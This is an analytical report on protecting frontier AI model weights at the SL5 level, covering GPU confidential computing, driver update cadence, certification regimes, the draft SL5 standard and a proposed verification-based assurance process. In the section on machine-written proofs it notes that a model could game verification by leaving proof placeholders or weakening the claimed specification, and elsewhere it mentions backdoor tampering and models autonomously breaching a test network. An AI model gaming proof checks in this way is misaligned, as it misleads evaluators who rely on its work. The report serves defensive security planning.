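Gu and colleagues studied the protected mode called confidential computing, which lets a customer use a server without trusting its owner. The model runs in a virtual machine, and the server's main processor encrypts that machine's memory so the host cannot read it. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt everything they exchange. On the GPU, a hardware barrier can block outside access to most of the memory, for example 90% of it.

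| Layer | Must the operator still trust it to keep the weights secret? |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM, root of trust and GPU firmware | Yes |
| Kernel driver and CUDA libraries | Yes, because they run inside the protected virtual machine |
| Host firmware and management controller | Mostly no |
| Host's hypervisor and operating system | Mostly no |
| Operating system inside the virtual machine | Yes |
| Network cards and switches between servers | No, if the virtual machine encrypts the traffic first |
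| Scheduler | Mostly no, if only approved virtual machines can obtain the key to the weights |
| Machine-learning framework | Yes |
| Main processor's isolation features and the key-release service | Yes; the protection depends on both |

The largest gain is on the host. Management controllers normally give technicians full access to a server, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that in the protected mode the GPU blocks every path from the controller to customer data. A flaw in the host's copy of Linux would no longer be enough to expose the weights.

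But the virtual machine usually runs Linux as well, so the trusted computing base again includes the same 40 million lines. This second copy is easier to defend because an attacker can be given fewer ways to reach a flaw in it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a minimal system with no remote login or administrator shell, which accepts only web requests from an approved gateway. A malicious request could still reach a flaw.

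The protection also has hardware limits. The H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, because NVIDIA considers attacks that open the package highly impractical. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". An SL5 attacker might well have the equipment for such an attack, so armed guards and locked rooms are still necessary.

Speed is a more immediate problem for a frontier model, which needs many GPUs. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that joins up to eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine and encrypts the links between them. NVIDIA's release notes from that month list a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per protected machine. Eight Hopper GPUs could already work together, but the links between them were not encrypted.

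The notes also list the protected mode as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs exchange data with the network without going through the main processor. Large training runs depend on fast exchange between servers, so their developers may have to leave the protected mode off and trust the host's software again.

NVIDIA's configuration template also shows how much one certificate would have to specify. It covers a single server with eight of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. An operator has to record the server's firmware, the processor's microcode, the host kernel, the virtual machine software and its patches, the GPU firmware, the driver, a hash of the system image and the key-release service. The evidence comes from the server maker, NVIDIA, the platform operator, the model provider and several others. The template's checks confirm that the machine starts, proves its identity, receives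 a key and answers requests, but they do not include an attempt to break in.

### How many releases pass during an evaluation

If an evaluation takes T months and a new version comes out every R months, about T/R new versions come out before the certificate is issued. For the driver, R can be estimated from NVIDIA's release notes.

The second edition of NVIDIA's R580 notes is dated 28 August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and the tenth is dated 15 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), which makes eight new editions in 291 days. Not all of them concern AI clusters, since the January edition gives only a Windows version (NVIDIA, 2026). The first Linux release after August was on 1 October (NVIDIA, *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)*, 2025), and others followed on 6 November (NVIDIA, 2025), 9 February, 28 April (NVIDIA, 2026) and 15 June.

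NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* (2026) covers the February release. Two other editions may have included Linux versions, so there were five to seven Linux releases in 257 days, or one every 1.4 to 2.1 months.

An operator could skip many of these releases, which fix ordinary bugs, but security fixes are harder to skip. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists the October 2025 version as closing security holes, and NVIDIA published further driver bulletins in May and September 2026. There may have been other security fixes, so the average gap between them was six months at most.

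NVIDIA starts a new long-term branch much less often. Its *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2026 as the end of support for R535, the previous long-term branch, and June 2028 for R580, which suggests a new long-term branch about every two years.

| What counts as a release | R | T = 6 months | T = 12 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any R580 driver for Linux | 1.4 to 2.1 months | 3 to 4 | 6 to 9 | 11 to 17 |
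| Driver with published security fixes | At most 6 months | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| New long-term branch | About 24 months | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A NIAP evaluation is limited to about six months, and Young's old estimate for EAL4 is 12 to 24 months. Nothing suggests that EAL6 would be faster.

If a laboratory had begun a 12-month evaluation of the October 2025 driver on its release day, the certificate would have arrived on 1 October 2026, one day after NVIDIA disclosed the 98 flaws. By then, at least four newer Linux versions would have been available.

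The calculation slightly overstates the problem because a maker can switch to a newer version during an evaluation, as NVIDIA did with DRIVE OS. But it understates the problem for a complete cluster, where several layers change independently. The number of changes is then T × (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + …), with one term for each layer. If three layers each have a release every two months, 18 changes could occur during a 12-month evaluation.

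A fix in one layer can also force changes in other layers that have their own certificates. The February driver needs a recent version of NVIDIA's monitoring software, and the driver will not start on some Hopper GPUs with old firmware. NVIDIA also warns that with one Red Hat Linux kernel update, the software that manages the links between GPUs stops because a network component is missing.

The last row of the table is more encouraging, because a certificate for something that stays the same throughout a branch could arrive while the branch is still in use. R580 appeared in August 2025, so even a 24-month evaluation that started immediately would leave ten months of support. But NVIDIA would have to keep the security-critical part of the driver unchanged for that long, and it has not promised to do so.

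### More flaws to fix in 2026

The release rates above may understate how often operators will need fixes. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin for its GPU drivers and related software. The September bulletin had 114, including those in the software that shares a GPU among virtual machines. Other products also had large updates that month. Security NEXT's headlines included 108 security fixes in a new version of the Chrome browser and 673 in Oracle's monthly update.

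AI models have become good at searching code for flaws, which probably explains part of the rise. It is unclear how many of NVIDIA's flaws AI found. Two bulletins are too few to establish a trend, and companies sometimes save up fixes for one large release.

A single new driver may fix all 114 flaws in a bulletin, so the number of flaws doesn't directly determine the number of releases. It has more effect on how much work each release causes. Fixes for dozens of serious flaws would almost certainly count as a major change under Common Criteria, so the maker would need a re-evaluation.

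The rise could be temporary if AI tools are clearing out old mistakes that people had missed. It could also last, because NVIDIA keeps adding code for new GPUs. Either way, anyone who starts a year-long evaluation of a large driver now should expect serious flaws to become public before the evaluation ends.

### NIAP's profile for computing platforms

No regime has a protection profile for AI accelerators. The closest fit is NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which treats a whole server as one product, including the main processors, GPUs, network cards, management controller and all their firmware. It excludes the operating system, hypervisor and applications, but NIAP has separate profiles for operating systems and virtualization.

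The profile has two versions for servers. One assumes that the server is in a physically secure data centre and adds requirements for administrator logins and audit records. The other also requires the server itself to resist physical attack. An SL5 site would have armed guards, but its operator also has to plan for attacks by insiders and so should ask for the stronger version.

Most of the profile concerns whether the server runs only authentic firmware. To test a typical update mechanism, evaluators try to install four firmware files: a valid one, one signed with the wrong key, a corrupted one and an unsigned one. The server must accept the first and reject the rest. Evaluators also alter the installed firmware and check that the server detects the change at the next start. If this is too slow or expensive, they can rely on the maker's test results, with NIAP's agreement.

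These tests are cheap enough to repeat for many products, and every maker of AI servers could reasonably submit to them. They would catch a server that accepts unsigned firmware, but not a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA has correctly signed, the kind described in the September bulletin.

The NIAP profile excludes direct attacks between tenants (different customers' software on the same server). A certified server could therefore have a GPU that lets one customer read another's weights. The profile does cover leaks between tenants through physical effects such as timing, and tenants' attacks on the firmware.

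The larger difficulty is in what the profile assumes:

- The maker's signing key is secure.
- The people who develop and build the firmware are not hostile.
- The hardware is free of tampering when it reaches the site.
- The root of trust contains nothing malicious, because nobody can verify this.
- Administrators are trustworthy.

An SL5 attacker would target these points. An optional requirement addresses one of them by having the server check the identity of critical parts, such as graphics processors, against a signed list from the maker, but the profile prescribes no test for this requirement.

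NIAP also assumes that the maker fixes known vulnerabilities promptly and that administrators install the fixes. But installing a fix replaces the certified version, so once a fix is released, an operator can keep running that version only by breaking an assumption on which the certificate depends.

Adding GPU separation would take time. The profile requires exact conformance and makers cannot combine it with other profiles, so NIAP would have to revise it or write a new one. The current profile took 15 months from first draft to publication in February 2022, and the second major version took another four years.

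### Verdicts by layer

The table gives a verdict for each layer under the two forms of Common Criteria evaluation. "Feasible now" means a maker could apply with roughly its present design if it gives the laboratory the required evidence.

| Layer | EAL6 or EAL7 | NIAP profile |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and root of trust | Feasible now: small, and fixed when the chip is made | Feasible now, as part of a server |
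| GPU firmware | Feasible after redesign: too large unless NVIDIA isolates a security core | Feasible now, as part of a server |
| Kernel driver | Not feasible: too large, with a release every six to nine weeks | Not feasible: no suitable profile |
| CUDA libraries | Not feasible: too large, with no public security specification | Not feasible: no suitable profile |
| Host firmware and management controller | Feasible after redesign: too many functions | Feasible now, as part of a server |
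| Hypervisor | Feasible after redesign: needs a small separation kernel | Feasible now, under the virtualization profile |
| Operating system | Not feasible for Linux: too large | Feasible now, under the operating-system profile |
| Network cards and switches | Feasible after redesign: closed firmware with many functions | Feasible now: cards as part of a server, switches probably under the network-device profile |
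| Scheduler | Not feasible: changes often and has no precise specification | Feasible after redesign, but would need new requirements on who may start jobs |
| Machine-learning framework | Not feasible: too large, and changes constantly | Not feasible: no suitable profile |

The boot ROM is the best candidate for the top certification levels. It cannot change after manufacture, so a new driver would not make its certificate out of date. NVIDIA's SPARK proofs for start-up code might supply some of the evidence, though nobody outside the company knows how much of that work would count.

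NSA approval of encryption products is not feasible for most layers, because their main job isn't encryption. Network links are the exception. An operator eligible to buy Type 1 equipment could put an encryptor on each link between sites now, and others could copy the two-layer design with commercial products. Encrypting every link inside a cluster would be much harder, because the GPUs exchange data so quickly that separate encryptors would be expensive and slow. The H100's FIPS certificate shows that a laboratory can test cryptography inside a GPU, but the FIPS programme doesn't cover the other layers' main risks.

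Cross-domain testing suits the device at the cluster's edge that controls what data may leave. It is not feasible for any of the layers, since none of them is a gateway between networks. The edge device could limit the damage from a flaw in the layers behind it, provided its rules for outgoing data are strict enough to stop someone from hiding model weights in normal traffic.

### Could an isolated cluster freeze its software?

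Much of the timing problem disappears if the operator stops installing new versions. A cluster with no outside connection could run one evaluated set of software for years, and any flaws would be less dangerous because fewer people could reach them. Defence organisations already run some equipment this way.

A cluster that runs one finished model could freeze its software for a year with fairly little disruption. A freeze would disrupt researchers who train new models much more, because they constantly need new framework features, and those may require newer CUDA libraries and a newer driver.

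Freezing a cluster at the wrong time can hurt performance even if the operator needs no new features. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes describe a version of its GPU communication library that slowed some programs by up to 10% in the protected mode for Hopper GPUs. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is like losing up to 1,000 of them. The next version fixed the slowdown. An operator who froze a Blackwell cluster that month would have kept the limit of one GPU per protected virtual machine, which would rule out running a frontier model in that mode.

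New hardware eventually forces a change too, because each generation of GPUs needs a driver written for it. An operator who buys new GPUs has to update the frozen cluster or build another one beside it. NVIDIA also stops fixing old driver branches, and support for R535 ended in June 2026. Without an extra compatibility package, R535 works only with CUDA 12, while R580 works with CUDA 13.

Isolation also does not prevent several kinds of attack. The worst flaw in the May 2026 bulletin allows only local attacks, by someone who can already run a program on the machine. In an AI cluster, every researcher can do that, and so can anyone who steals a researcher's account. Malicious code can also arrive in a dataset, software package or model file that someone carries in. Hardware implants and physical attacks by staff do not need a network connection.

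The flaws in frozen software also become public over time. When NVIDIA publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. An intelligence service that knows which version a cluster runs can then use an identical machine to prepare its attack, and wait for an insider to carry the attack into the cluster.

In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier to a financial company asks whether it has to fix that flaw on machines with no outside connection, since every update needs an offline transfer and formal approval. The 11 servers listed were running five different driver versions, and eight had versions older than the fixes that heise reported in autumn 2025. One site is weak evidence, but it suggests that isolation can lead operators to neglect machines rather than keep them all on one carefully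 chosen version.

A site that serves outside users cannot be fully isolated, because requests have to come in and answers have to go out. Its operator could still freeze the boot firmware and the host for long periods while updating the serving software that outsiders can reach. Even a fully isolated site should install the fix for a flaw like the built-in credential in NVIDIA's server-management software, because any insider who learns the credential could use it.

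## The draft SL5 standard

To protect a whole cluster against an SL5 attacker, an operator needs a specification that covers buildings, networks, staff and chips as well as software. The SL5 Task Force published a first draft of such a specification in March 2026. The draft specifies many demanding security functions, but it leaves most of the assurance to the companies that adopt it.

### Authors and timetable

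*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the task force as a non-profit effort that started in March 2025. Six people wrote the draft, with contributions from about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government security experts and data-centre providers. A group of security executives gave advice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers among the participants, which is important because much of the draft concerns chips.

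The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Redesigning a chip or shielding a building takes longer than six months, so the draft covers only measures that have to start years ahead. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* instead recommends starting a standard with a baseline of current best practice. Starting with the slowest measures suits the task force's deadline, but it leaves most everyday security to a later version.

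That version does not seem to have appeared. The standard was still at version 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026. In November, MATS, a training programme where three of the authors supervise researchers, listed the "next iteration" as work to be done. MATS also reports that the team is building a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier AI companies. Building it should expose impractical requirements early, though someone outside the team would have to judge the result.

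### An overlay on NIST's catalogue

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue describes each control in general terms and leaves blanks for organisations to fill in. For example, one control requires diverse technology for certain components but leaves the organisation to choose which ones. The draft specifies the encryptors between sites and requires at least two suppliers for them.

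This saves a lot of work, because many companies that sell to the US government already follow the catalogue, and auditors know it well. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommended using an overlay until AI data centres have their own standard. The task force plans to build the complete version on IL6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle secret data. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online selection of controls, also starts from IL6.

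The disadvantage is that companies decide how to fill any blanks the draft leaves in its controls. In the control on developer testing, for example, the draft leaves blank how deep and how broad the testing must be.

The draft also does not require any Common Criteria level. It mentions Common Criteria only in text reprinted from NIST, which refers readers to the standard, ISO 15408, for information about design and formal models. None of the draft's controls requires formal verification, although RAND's SL5 benchmark requires it for the hardware most critical to the weights. A later version could add both requirements. But high-level certification takes years and has to start with the design, so it is one of the slow measures that the first draft was meant to cover.

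### Signed code in the weight enclaves

The draft keeps weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each stay within one building. Every system that needs direct access to the weights has to be inside, including training and serving systems. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. The draft sets no figure, but at 100 kilobits per second a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years to copy out. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, provided the device enforcing it has no flaw. The draft does not require an independent evaluation of that device.

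The draft allows only code that the company has tested and signed to run in an enclave, and nobody may write or edit programs there interactively. A digital signature shows that someone with the signing key approved that exact file, and it remains valid even if the reviewer missed a serious flaw. The rule's value therefore depends on the tests, which the draft says should be appropriate to attacks by states. For details, it refers to the control on developer testing, where the added guidance covers counterfeit parts, component origins, configuration settings and physical inspection. These are sensible checks on a delivered chip, but they would find few flaws in a program.

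Signing each program separately also leaves a gap, because a GPU runs thousands of small programs in an order that the host computer chooses. An attacker who controls the host could use one approved program to copy the weights and another, which normally returns results, to send the copy out, even though both programs are harmless in normal use.

The draft suggests two remedies. Firmware could accept only approved sequences, or developers could merge many steps into larger programs and verify that these do not leak. The task force does not yet know whether either would work for training and the other main uses of a model.

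The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where AI models may write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review. But a protected model must be trained inside, so every correction to its training code must first be tested and signed. Tests that take minutes would let researchers keep their usual pace but provide little assurance against a state attacker, while a thorough review of each change would slow the work badly.

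### Accelerators and sample tests

Accelerators in an enclave must use keys built into the chip to check that the manufacturer has signed their firmware, and must reject any other firmware even if an attacker has full control of the host. This would stop an intruder at the data centre from installing altered firmware, but would not protect against flaws or malicious code in firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

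The draft also requires accelerators to encrypt the data they exchange with each other, prove their identity, and keep the host out of their memory. Protection against tampering has to cover the circuits that do the calculations, because the weights are unencrypted there.

Buyers have to agree on these features with the chip maker before it sends the design to the factory. The task force lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question, and the schedule is tight. The H100 took three years and ten months to go from its first product brief to a FIPS certificate. The end of 2029 is three years and nine months after the draft's publication, and that time would also have to cover designing the chip. The draft avoids part of this delay by not requiring certificates for accelerators.

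Instead, the operator tests a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. Testers check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. If a feature is missing or broken in every unit, testing a few will probably reveal it. But these tests show only that the features work under the conditions tried, and a state's engineers would look for other conditions where they fail.

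Sampling is also weak against tampering with a few units. If an attacker alters 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the operator would have to test about 2,600. Even then, an altered accelerator would pass if all the tested features still worked. The draft also calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware, which might find an added component but would probably miss a small change inside a chip.

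### Two encryptors between sites

Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Each must use a cryptographic module validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above. The layered design comes from the NSA's CSfC programme, but the draft leaves out CSfC's requirements that products pass NIAP evaluation and that their makers promise to fix vulnerabilities. It also does not rule out using products from different suppliers that share a software library.

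The draft describes NSA Type 1 encryptors as a higher standard that may be preferable if the government cooperates. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves unresolved whether FIPS Level 3 is sufficient. If it is not, most AI companies could not solve the problem alone, because they cannot normally buy Type 1 equipment.

The task force also doubts that anyone can secure long-distance links against such attackers, even with several validated encryptors in a row. The draft therefore forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites and requires large amounts of data to be moved on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

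### Sites that certify themselves

The secure areas around the enclaves follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. An agency official decides whether the government's own rooms meet those rules, but under the draft, the company's own security officer decides whether its site does.

There are practical reasons to keep such decisions inside the company. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) called US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry and noted that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. The draft therefore also relies on private background checks, with a form modelled on the government's. But the task force lists as open questions whether private checks are enough and whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

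How much it matters who checks compliance probably depends on the requirement. Racks in the enclaves must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power to a ten-billionth. A competent technician with the right instruments should get the same reading whoever pays for the test. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether guards respond to an alarm within five minutes. But no instrument can measure whether software testing is appropriate to attacks by states, so a security officer has to judge it. That requires knowing how states attack, which intelligence agencies know much better than the officer does. The officer must also be free to delay a project that the employer wants to finish.

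Self-certification is more useful to the company than to outsiders. Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. If a company's own officer decided whether it had reached the level, a government would be rewarding the company based only on its own claim.

### Inspection in other industries

Other industries have tried many combinations of self-regulation and outside inspection. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare American regimes that make companies protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. They count seven regimes, but their overview lists the eight in this table.

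| Regime | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's inspectors | Fines, or loss of the licence |
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Department of Homeland Security | Its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Fines or closure, until the legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP) | Industry body, with federal approval | Industry body and its regional partners | Fines |
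| Contractors with classified data (NISP) | Federal government | A Pentagon security agency | Loss of access to classified work |
| Contractors with sensitive defence data (DFARS) | Pentagon | Traditionally the contractors themselves | Loss of contracts |
| Cloud services for federal agencies (FedRAMP) | Federal government | Independent assessors | Loss of authorisation |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Department of Health and Human Services | The department's Office for Civil Rights | Fines |
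| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | Council of card companies | Outside assessors, or the merchant itself | Fines, or loss of the right to take cards |

The electricity industry is the closest precedent for the SL5 draft. For years its standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. The industry body asked for stronger legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005. The card companies could enforce their standard without a law because they control payment networks that shops need. The SL5 Task Force has neither legal powers nor a service it can withhold.

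Outside inspection has often been weak too. The number of investigators of health-data breaches fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Some of the scanning tools used to check card systems missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services without authorisation. Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. An SL5 inspectorate could easily develop the same problems, especially as few people understand both AI clusters and state attackers.

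Mitch and colleagues offer four options for AI developers and do not recommend one for every case:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A new body in the Commerce Department would inspect sites, commission government penetration tests and impose penalties up to suspension of operations.
- The government could extend FedRAMP to AI developers that want to sell to federal agencies. Independent assessors would check them, and those that fell short could lose their authorisation.
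- An industry consortium could certify its members after outside audits and publish the results.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help such as intelligence, staff vetting and penetration tests.

Mitch and colleagues rate only the first option as high for security and able to defend against states, but they also expect it to cost companies the most. They suggest government-led rules if policymakers believe that frontier AI could become catastrophic, and lighter ones if policymakers see less danger. The ratings are informed guesses, because the researchers had too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

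Legislation has since begun at state level. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A company could meet a general duty of this kind with protection far below SL5. To require more, legislators or regulators would have to specify a level of protection and appoint someone to check that companies meet it.

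## What a workable assurance process needs

Existing certification regimes can examine a small, stable product thoroughly or a large one lightly. None can thoroughly evaluate a GPU driver that changes every six to nine weeks. A workable process would therefore focus most of the evaluators' effort on a few small parts that keep the weights secret, and assume that an attacker may control everything else. Nobody seems to have published a complete version of this process, but existing proposals contain many of the pieces. The others described here are inferred from how certification has worked so far.

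### A small core

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, drawing on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Independent assessment came seventh and formal verification ninth. The paper suggests proving specific limits, such as how much data a machine can send out, because verification cannot remove every risk. Four parts of a cluster are small enough to verify this way and matter most for secrecy.

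| Part of the core | What it must guarantee | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | The accelerator runs only firmware that its maker has signed and an evaluator has approved | Signature: Thiergart and colleagues. Evaluator's approval: inference |
| Memory isolation | The host cannot read accelerator memory that holds decrypted weights | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Key handling | The key to the weights goes only to machines with approved software, and no program can copy it | Protected key storage: Thiergart and colleagues. Proof of the release rule: inference |
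| Outbound gate | Only a fixed amount of data can leave the enclave each day, whatever the software inside does | Limit: Thiergart and colleagues. Proof: Gekker and colleagues |

All four could be independently evaluated at EAL6 or above, though this is also an inference from the data diode and the smartcard chips that have reached those levels.

The gate is a good example of something simple enough to prove. Suppose it keeps a counter of the bits it may send. The counter rises by r each second, up to a maximum of b. Each outgoing bit lowers it by one, and nothing leaves when it reaches zero. In any period of t seconds,

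bits sent ≤ b + rt

because the counter starts at no more than b and gains no more than rt. Evaluators would still have to show that the circuits implement this counter and that no other path leads out. That is far less work than proving anything about a driver.

At a limit of 100 kilobits per second, a terabyte of weights would take years to send out, but a 256-bit key would take less than three milliseconds. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted drive in transit between sites would need only the key. The gate and the key handling therefore protect against different thefts, and both need proof.

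Thiergart and colleagues point out that the limit also assumes a model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, so a public service that sends a million tokens per second needs 17 megabits per second. At that rate, an attacker who could encode weights in every answer could extract a terabyte in five and a half days. The gate suits a company that uses its best model for internal research much better than one that serves it to the public.

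### Confining the rest

The driver, the CUDA libraries, the operating system, the scheduler and the machine-learning framework are outside the core. The operator still installs security fixes for these programs and gives the programs ordinary testing, but the secrecy of the weights should not depend on their being free of flaws. They run inside the enclave, where monitoring software watches their traffic and checks each machine's attestation reports. Thiergart and colleagues ask for these checks to be continuous, with logs that reveal any alteration. Gekker and colleagues note that a company running its own model can also inspect traffic that a cloud provider would have to keep private.

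This works only if the confined software cannot reconfigure the core. The accelerator therefore has to control its own memory protection, which on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the main processor's protected mode. Every way out of the enclave needs a limit, including the management network, removable drives and failed parts sent back for repair. The interface between the core and everything else also has to stay the same for years, or each driver release would reopen the evaluation.

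The most serious objection is that drivers and libraries have to handle decrypted weights, so an attacker who controls this software can read the weights even if the design treats it as untrusted. This is true for training on current hardware. The only remaining barriers are the gate and the site's physical security, and a malicious library could hide pieces of the weights in a log file for an accomplice to carry out.

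Better accelerators would remove part of the problem by letting the driver see only encrypted data. In the design Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to a region of memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts any results before restoring access. The programs that run on the accelerator would still see the weights, so someone would have to approve both the programs and the order in which they run.

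Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a "secure weight module" that has no operating system, hypervisor or driver. Its circuits would perform only the operations needed to run a model, and a separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything else. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, with no path for copying them into the area that holds inputs and outputs. This resolves the objection for a finished model but not for training, which constantly rewrites the weights. The module is also probably several years away, and an attacker could still use the model's outputs to help train an imitation of it.

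None of this stops confined software from damaging the model. A malicious library that cannot send the weights out might still alter them to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that such tampering has received much less attention than theft. An operator who fears sabotage needs further checks on the training data and the finished model.

### One driver update, step by step

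Each update would go through six steps. The procedure as a whole is an inference, though several steps have published precedents.

1. **Reproducible build.** Two teams compile the maker's source code on separate machines and check that both get exactly the files the maker shipped. The SolarWinds intruders inserted their backdoor while the company's software was being built, and this check would probably have exposed it.
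2. **Comparison.** Evaluators compare the new source code with the approved version. They separate changes to the core or its interface from changes to confined software, much as the EU scheme separates kinds of patch.
3. **Proofs and tests.** Computers rerun every proof about the core, and testers try to break out of the enclave. Gekker and colleagues also want tools that can prove a rewritten program behaves like the original.
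4. **Independent approval.** Two people sign the update. Thiergart and colleagues already require two people to authorise operations on weights, but the outside signatory proposed here is an inference.
5. **Attestation.** Every machine reports what it is running. The key service releases the key to the weights only if that version is on the approved list.
6. **Rollback.** If the update fails, the operator returns to the previous approved version. The list must drop versions with serious flaws, or an attacker could reinstall one.

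Suppose NVIDIA fixes a critical flaw in the driver of a cluster with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. The SL5 benchmark allows seven days. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Day | Work | What would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | NVIDIA gives evaluators the source code and build instructions | Missing source code |
| 1 | Two teams build the driver | An unexplained difference between the files |
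| 1–2 | Evaluators sort the changes | A change to the core or its interface |
| 3 | Proofs rerun; testers attack a copy of the enclave with dummy weights | A failed proof or a successful escape |
| 4 | Two people approve; the operator updates 12 servers | Crashes or incorrect attestation reports |
| 5–6 | The operator updates the other 1,238 servers in batches | The same faults |
| 7 | The key service stops accepting the old driver | Too many servers still waiting |

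The schedule is realistic for a small fix. At 200 lines an hour, a release with 100,000 changed lines would take 500 hours to read, which is two full working days for about 31 people. For a release that large, evaluators would have to read only the riskiest changes and rely on confinement for the rest.

NVIDIA would also have to separate the firmware that enforces memory isolation from its driver updates. The driver package includes the firmware for the GPU's resource manager, and the two versions have to match, so a driver update usually changes code on the GPU as well. The seven-day route is possible only if a smaller piece of firmware below the resource manager enforces memory isolation and stays unchanged.

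A fix for a flaw in the core would need a longer evaluation, but the operator could install it after a quick outside review, before the evaluation ends. If the flaw is severe enough, the safest choice may be to withhold the key and stop the cluster.

### Machine-written proofs

AI could shorten the third step because a small, separate program checks every finished proof and rejects faulty ones, no matter who or what wrote them. The evaluator therefore does not have to trust the model.

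Many proofs about software concern statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before program C runs, Q is true afterwards. For a firmware loader, P might be that the file fits in the buffer, C the code that copies it, and Q that no memory outside the buffer has changed. Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of work, and seL4's took 20 person-years.

Models are now good at many of these tasks. AutoVerus, a system published in 2025 by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, proved more than 90% of 150 mostly small Rust programs correct. VeruSAGE, a study from late 2025, used 849 harder proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems. Its best combination of model and software agent completed more than 80% of them.

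seL4's own proofs have been more difficult for general models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that human experts proved in three steps. Existing models failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages from the theorem prover. The researchers instead had a specially trained model propose one step at a time, with a rule-based program to repair its mistakes. Four months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tried a much simpler design. It gave whole lemmas (intermediate theorems) to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and let the agent write each proof however it liked.

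These tasks are easier than a real update in one respect, because they mostly start from a statement people have already written, while an update may change what the program should do. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is closer to a real update, since it tests whether models can fix real software problems and prove the result.

A model with a high success rate can still leave much of the work undone. If an update breaks the proofs of 50 lemmas and the model repairs 80% of them, people still have to prove the other ten, which are probably the hardest. The evaluator must also prevent shortcuts. Proof languages have placeholders that let an author assume a statement without proving it, so the build has to reject any proof that contains one. A model could make a proof easier by weakening the claim, so only people outside the programming team should be able to change the specification.

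A model can also judge whether code meets its specification. *FM-Agent* (2026) uses this method to check larger systems. The method should help evaluators find flaws in a driver, but a model's judgement is not a proof. A second model is a poor check on the first because, as Gekker and colleagues warn, models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Two AI reviewers should therefore not count as the two signatures on an update.

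AI could plausibly cut the time needed to repair proofs for a core of a few thousand lines of code from weeks to days. It would do less to speed up certification as a whole, because products also wait for site audits and government reviewers.

### The December 2026 network test

AI helps attackers too. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April, the best any model had done was break into a small, weakly defended network.

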